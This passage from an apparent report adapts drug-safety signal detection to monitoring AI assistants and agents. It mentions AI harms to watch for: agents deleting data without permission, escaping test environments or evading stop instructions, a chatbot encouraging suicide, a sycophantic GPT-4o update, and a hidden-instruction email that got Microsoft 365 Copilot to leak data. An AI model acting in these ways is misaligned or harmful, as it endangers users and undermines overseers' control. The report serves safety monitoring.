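7.85 × (λ₀ + λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)²

units of exposure. The table gives the millions of sessions needed for each version.

| Old rate per million sessions | Rate rises by half | Rate doubles | Rate rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 157 | 47 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

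The rate in the first row is about the same as that of the four insurers' assistants, which together handled 42 million sessions a year. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take all four assistants more than two years, even if sessions were split equally between the old and new versions. If only 1% of users received the new version, detection would require about 32 million sessions on it and 3.1 billion on the old one. All these figures would be higher if some failures shared a cause.

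A staged release can therefore catch a disaster quickly but will miss a modest increase in a rare harm. One solution is to count the bad answers that precede the harm. In the audit described earlier, the health assistant wrongly discouraged urgent care in 400 of every million sessions about urgent symptoms. To detect a doubling of that rate, reviewers would need to check about 59,000 such sessions for each version.

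Developers can also replay stored prompts through both versions of a model, a method with no equivalent in medicine. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a replay and a small randomised experiment are enough to estimate how well each model would do. The replay shows what each model would have produced, and the experiment shows how such outputs affect users. The large usage log is then needed only to reduce random error. However, the proof covers only single answers. In a long conversation, what the user writes next depends on the model's last reply, so replaying the old messages no longer shows what would have happened.

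Before trusting such a comparison, a company can compare two random groups that both have the old version. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* similarly compares people vaccinated against influenza on odd days of the month with those vaccinated on even days. A difference between the groups would point to a fault in the data or the analysis. This check can't detect confounding by use, because the two groups do the same kinds of work.

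Some comparisons are hard to randomise. Kireyev points out that testing a weaker refusal policy means deliberately answering risky requests, and that companies using another firm's model can't adjust its refusals. Srivastava and Sah suggest using legal thresholds instead. If a rule required human review of payments above $10,000, an analyst could compare payments just below and just above that amount. This works only if people don't split payments to stay under the limit.

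### A changing product under the same name

Comparing matched cohorts requires assuming that everyone in a group received the same treatment, which may not hold if a product is updated during the study. Suppose product A had 8 incidents per million uses until an update at the end of June and 2 afterwards, while product B had 4 all year. With steady use, A's annual rate is 5, so A looks worse than B even though its current rate is half of B's. Comparing B with A's first half-year wouldn't show how the current products compare either.

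The remedy is to compare exact versions over the same weeks. Kireyev did this for one of the study's two collections of conversations, checking that at least 99.7% of each sample came from a single version. Customers who see only a general product name often can't do this.

Developers can also repeat a fixed set of tests on each release. Wang and colleagues designed their rebuilt incidents for this purpose, and the tests cost $0.54 to $47 per model. If a new model repeats an incident that earlier models avoided, that counts as a regression. Finding no harm is weaker evidence, because zero harmful runs out of 15 is still compatible with a failure rate of about 20%.

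### Misuse that responds to safeguards

Intentional misuse creates a problem with few parallels in drug safety, because attackers react to safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse each of two systems, and 10% succeed. System A then adds a filter that halves the success rate.

| | Successes at A | Successes at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Filter, nobody moves | 50 | 100 | 150 |
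| Filter, 400 people move from A to B | 30 | 140 | 170 |

In the last row, B looks almost five times as dangerous as A, although B's safeguards haven't changed and an attempt there is only twice as likely to succeed as one at A. A's count fell by 70, but the filter prevented only 30 successes in total. Matching users would not fix this, because A's filter changed what happened at B.

People may also stay and try again. If everyone at A made two attempts instead of one, the success rate per attempt would still be 5%, but about 98 people would succeed, almost as many as before. Kireyev attributes the study's one clearly positive estimate, for GPT-3.5, to persistent users who retried refused requests, though the estimate's interval includes no effect. Wang and colleagues found that defences that match an action's text were weaker than others because rephrased attacks still got through.

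Even with random assignment, an attacker whose account has the new filter can open another account without it. This moves successful attacks into the comparison group and exaggerates the filter's benefit. Randomising by region makes switching harder, and counting successful attackers across both groups shows whether total harm fell. Accidents are easier to compare because no attacker is switching accounts, and they may be the larger problem for agents. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker.

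## Deciding which signals to act on

The analyses so far produce estimates, and someone must then decide what to do about them. Drug regulators make this decision in stages. A quick statistical screen picks out suspicious pairs of products and events, reviewers read the reports behind them, and only the pairs that still look worrying lead to expensive studies or regulatory action.

### From a score to a decision

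The FDA screens vaccine reports by EB05, the lower bound on the shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports (EBGM). Martin (2012), in *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System data mining*, explains that in theory any EBGM above 1 indicates disproportionate reporting, but following up every such vaccine-event pair would produce too many findings and duplicated work. The FDA therefore picks out pairs with an EB05 of at least 2, though Martin calls the choice of threshold subjective.

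Reviewers then look for other explanations. The event may already be on the label, or another vaccine given at the same visit may have caused it. Some codes don't describe an illness. In Martin's illustrative list, for example, incorrect storage of a vaccine passes the threshold with an EB05 of 2.1.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre follows a similar order. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes a statistical screen, then a brief manual review that removes well-known effects and cases with an obvious other cause, and then an in-depth assessment by staff or outside experts.

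In its white paper, the FDA states that data mining "cannot be used in isolation to establish causality". Reviewers also need case records, medical literature and epidemiological studies. For example, data mining showed unusual levels of liver damage among users of the weight-loss supplement Hydroxycut. Clinical records then showed that the timing was consistent with the supplement causing the damage and that most cases had no other apparent cause. The manufacturer recalled the product in May 2009. For drugs, the FDA can also change the label, require a plan to manage the risk, or suspend marketing.

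EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* advises organisations to specify and validate their decision process in advance where possible, and to document it in every case. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome signal.

### Three signals and what became of them

In late 2010 the FDA's screen linked the flu vaccine Fluzone with febrile seizures, fever-induced fits in young children. Martin gives the figures for Fluzone and Prevnar 13, a pneumococcal vaccine that many of the same children received.

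| Vaccine | Reports | Expected, unadjusted | Ratio | Expected, adjusted for age, sex and year | Ratio | EBGM | EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluzone 2010–11 | 41 | 17.9 | 2.28 | 10.7 | 3.84 | 3.36 | 2.44 |
| Prevnar 13 | 42 | 11.2 | 3.75 | 31.3 | 1.34 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

Prevnar 13 looked worse before the adjustment for age and almost normal afterwards, because the vaccine is given mainly to young children, who have most of the febrile seizures.

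*Assessment of Febrile Seizures After Trivalent Influenza Vaccines* (Kawai, Martin and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the FDA began screening reports from the 2010–11 flu season in October and had found the signal by 23 November. By 13 December, reviewers had examined 42 cases. All the children had recovered, and 86% of the seizures had occurred on the day of vaccination or the day after. The FDA told the public on 20 January 2011.

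Two studies then measured the risk. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the records of several medical care organisations, found that children had seizures 2.4 times as often just after flu vaccination as they did later (interval 1.2 to 4.7). A larger FDA study of 618,204 doses found no significant increase, with an upper limit of 2.39. Its estimates of extra cases imply a ratio of about 1.35, so the two studies are compatible. Even the upper limit would mean only about seven extra seizures per 100,000 doses at the most vulnerable age. The FDA replaced its 2011 notice and asked for no label changes, although Fluzone's prescribing information already mentioned febrile convulsions, according to CIDRAP's *Reports detail risk of seizures in kids after flu vaccination*.

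The screen may also have missed a real risk from Prevnar 13. The Datalink found a ratio of 2.5 (1.3 to 4.7), while the larger study found 1.61 (0.91 to 2.82). If the risk is real, the adjusted score may have been only 1.29 because the expected count came largely from other childhood vaccines that also cause fever.

The second signal concerns two drugs for an overactive thyroid, propylthiouracil and methimazole. Doctors had used them interchangeably in children for over 60 years. According to the FDA's white paper, staff expected strong signals of liver injury for propylthiouracil but were surprised to find none for methimazole. For severe liver injury, the two drugs' intervals didn't overlap. This comparison is more convincing than most because both drugs treat the same disease. Doctors now reserve propylthiouracil for women who need treatment in the first trimester of pregnancy.

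The third signal, which came too late, concerned Sprint Fidelis, a lead (the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart). When a lead fractures, the device may deliver painful shocks for no reason or fail to deliver a necessary one. The FDA became aware of the problem in January 2007, and the manufacturer, Medtronic, withdrew the lead that October. By then, Medtronic had confirmed 665 fractures in returned leads, out of about 268,000 implanted worldwide, and identified five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor.

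The FDA's white paper says that data mining could have detected the signal in March 2006, ten months earlier. *Disproportionality analysis for signal detection of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator-related adverse events* (2012) compared the 11 lead brands with the most reports and found that Fidelis had the highest EB05 in 2006 for both fractures and inappropriate shocks. But the researchers already knew which lead had failed, and one of the 11 brands had to have the highest score. A fair test would also count how many non-defective leads the method would have flagged.

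Exposure data might have given an even earlier warning. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Use of an automated safety surveillance tool* describes a simulation that used a registry of patients with Fidelis or an older, reliable lead. A single Fidelis failure in October 2005 triggered an alert that persisted in every later monthly analysis. But when the researchers matched similar patients, the first alert came in July 2006.

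### Fewer false alarms and more missed signals

Shrunken scores usually flag fewer pairs than unshrunken ones. In *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms*, EBGM produced the fewest signals of the methods compared. This is an advantage only if the signals it left out were false, and the study had no definitive list of true reactions to check them against.

An unshrunken ratio can give useful early warnings. In 2010, an Australian flu vaccine caused fever and seizures in young children. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* found that the proportional reporting ratio would have produced a signal by 28 March, 15 days before clinicians raised the alarm and 26 days before Australia suspended the child vaccination programme. The ratio was only 2.12, so shrinkage might have delayed the signal.

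Shrunken scores can also miss a known reaction. *Application of an empiric Bayesian data mining algorithm to reports of pancreatitis* (2004) tested the FDA's method on three antipsychotic drugs whose labels list pancreatitis. The method flagged none of them, although one of the drugs had 88 reports of pancreatitis. Shrinkage barely changes a ratio based on 88 reports, so the threshold and a high expected count are likelier causes. Yet the FDA's white paper includes pancreatitis with this class of drugs among the signals that data mining helped evaluate. The method's success can depend on how the analyst sets it up.

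According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the European research consortium PROTECT concluded that analysts can set the threshold by balancing early detection against the number of signals and the staff available to review them.

A threshold can also adapt to the data. Tan and colleagues contrast fixed thresholds with a likelihood-ratio test whose threshold is set to limit false alarms. Huang and Chakraborty calculate each pair's probability of being a non-signal, then choose a threshold at which they expect at most about 5% of flagged pairs to be false. Both approaches limit errors due to chance, but not errors due to reporting bias.

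Tests on established reactions may make all these methods look better than they are. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* discusses a comparison of 15 drug–event pairs, in which reporting ratios correlated with the risks measured in observational studies. But the researchers had picked pairs with evidence already strong enough for European regulators to act, so the results are weak evidence of how well the ratios work for harms that nobody has recognised yet.

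### The first report of a grave harm

The main objection to shrinkage for AI is that it discounts the first report of a new and severe harm. With the Gamma(2, 2) prior from the screening examples, a single report cannot raise the estimated ratio above 3/2 = 1.5. Even if the expected count is near zero, the fifth percentile of the ratio's posterior distribution doesn't reach 2 until the seventh report. Reviewers should not wait for seven reports to act on a harm as severe as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers.

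European drug regulators keep a fixed list of "designated medical events", such as bone-marrow failure and the skin reaction toxic epidermal necrolysis, and reviewers check reports of these whatever the statistics show. Medicines cause a large share of such events, so even one well-documented case can be strong evidence that a drug was responsible. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* notes that signals in general often start with a person reading individual reports.

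AI companies and regulators could adopt the same rule. They would write a short list of grave events and investigate every credible report of one within a fixed number of days, without calculating a score. For the insurers' assistants and for AI agents, the list might include:

- a death or permanent injury after an assistant discouraged urgent care
- a suicide attempt that a chatbot encouraged or helped to plan
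- an agent destroying live data or backups without permission
- an agent getting out of a test environment or evading an instruction to stop

Near misses should qualify too, because an agent that almost deleted a hospital's backups may have the same fault as one that deleted them. But the list has to stay short, because if it grows to cover every privacy complaint, serious cases will wait in the same queue as trivial ones.

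A fixed list also misses harms that nobody foresaw, so reviewers should read any report that fits no category, along with a random sample of the rest. The statistical screen is still needed for harms like the seizures after Fluzone, which are familiar and usually mild, and so raise suspicion only when there are unusually many of them.

### Finding the cause of a single incident

Reviewers must work out what caused an incident, and the report alone is seldom enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into three groups. System factors include training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's observable failures to notice information, interpret it, choose an action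 or carry it out.

To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

- **Activity logs:** the prompts, outside information, reasoning traces, outputs and actions, with timestamps
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version, its settings, a record of recent changes and, for severe incidents, access to the model itself
- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it returned, and any errors

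Public databases contain almost none of this information. For example, a flaw let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues point out that public information doesn't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. The two failures would need different fixes.

With the logs and the exact version, investigators can rerun the task and remove one suspected cause at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with their rebuilt incidents. They need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, by the rule of three. Removing causes one at a time can miss a failure that several causes produce together. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI said the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.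 Reasoning traces help, but they don't always reflect how the model reached its output.

Companies also have to keep the evidence long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. If reports about agents arrived as slowly as reports about autonomous vehicles reach the AI Incident Database, about 41% would arrive more than 30 days after the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money, even if nobody has reported an incident.

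### Letting the cost of errors set the threshold

Requiring an EB05 of 2 means requiring a 95% probability that the true reporting ratio is above 2, which is a lot to ask before somebody reads a few reports. Let p be the probability that a harm is real, R the cost of a needless review and M the cost of missing a real harm. A review is worthwhile when (1 − p) × R is less than p × M, which means when

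p > R / (R + M)

For this threshold to be 95%, a needless review would have to be 19 times as bad as a missed harm. Limited staff is a better justification for a high cut-off, since Martin notes that the FDA's physicians have other important duties.

Suppose a needless review costs an insurer $5,000 in staff time, while missing a harm that continues for a year costs $495,000. The probability threshold for a review is then 5,000/(5,000 + 495,000), or 1%. The next table shows how the decision changes with the costs. It uses the Gamma(2, 2) prior and, for now, treats any true reporting ratio above 2 as a real harm. The percentages in the headings are the probabilities that the true ratio is above 2.

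| Cost of a missed harm, relative to a needless review | Threshold | 4 reports, 0.4 expected (65%) | 1 report, 0.01 expected (24%) | 1 report, 1 expected (6%) | 20 reports, 20 expected (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | 50% | Review | No | No | No |
| 9 | 10% | Review | Review | No | No |
| 99 | 1% | Review | Review | Review | No |

Given the insurer's costs, a single report justifies a review even when the analyst expected one report. The score is still useful because it lets the analyst set aside the harm that had 20 reports when 20 were expected.

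A high reporting ratio can also come from publicity or confounding. If only one in five such ratios reflects a real harm, the 65% in the third column becomes 13%. That is still far above the 1% threshold for reading the four reports, so somebody should read them. But if needlessly suspending the assistant would cost $495,000, the threshold for suspension is 50%, and 13% isn't enough, so the insurer needs a separate threshold for each action.

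When staff can't do every worthwhile review, they can start with those that have the highest p × M. A 6% chance of a $5 million harm comes before a 65% chance of a $100,000 harm.

### Looking at the data every week

An operator with live logs can recalculate its results every week, but each look at the data increases the overall chance of a false alarm. The table shows this effect for a standard two-sided test when nothing is wrong and equal amounts of new data arrive between looks. The test raises an alarm when the estimate is more than a set number of standard errors from its expected value.

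| Looks | Chance of a false alarm with a limit of 1.96 | Limit that keeps the total chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

Twenty independent tests would give a false alarm 64% of the time. The chance is lower here because each look reuses the earlier data.

Sequential monitoring sets a stricter limit before the data arrive, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at a chosen level over the whole period. The Vaccine Safety Datalink did this for its weekly checks on seizures. It compared a log likelihood ratio with a critical value fixed in advance. For n incidents when the analyst expected μ by that date, and n is larger than μ, the ratio is

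n × ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)

Suppose an analyst expects ten incidents over a year and calculates that a critical value of 3.5 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at about 5%. When the expected count reaches three, eight incidents give a test statistic of 2.8 and nine give 3.9, so the alarm comes at nine. A single test at that point would have needed only seven incidents, but the stricter limit lets the analyst check every week instead of waiting until the end of the year.

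The choice of comparison also affects how soon an alarm is raised. The Datalink's comparison with earlier flu seasons raised an alarm in the week of 14 November 2010. Its self-controlled comparison, which requires later data about each child, didn't raise one until the week of 26 December.

Restarting the monitoring with each model update raises the overall chance of a false alarm. If a developer releases ten versions a year and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one that year is about 40%. Allowing 0.5% per version lowers the yearly chance to about 5%, but makes real problems slower to detect. For a grave harm, the developer may reasonably prefer more false alarms to slower detection.

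### Publishing signals without ranking vendors

An AI regulator could publish signals the way the FDA does in the quarterly list required by a 2007 US law. The FDA tells readers that a listing is not advice to stop taking the drug, and it later adds its decision to the page. Publishing the outcome matters as much as the first announcement, because people who read only the 2011 notice about Fluzone would misunderstand the evidence.

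Raw counts are easier to misuse. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses inappropriate shocks from two kinds of implanted defibrillator. Reports per device distributed suggest a rate of 3.5% for devices with a lead under the skin and 0.2% for those with a lead through a vein, but trials and large registries have found comparable rates. If the true rates are equal, people were 17.5 times as likely to report a shock when the lead was under the skin. The article suggests that doctors report problems more often when they are unsure how to manage them.

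Ranking AI vendors by number of incidents, or even by incidents per user, would have the same fault. It would also reward vendors for discouraging complaints. Anyone who publishes counts by vendor should give the exposure, case definition and reporting method with each count, and should not rank the vendors when these differ or are unknown.
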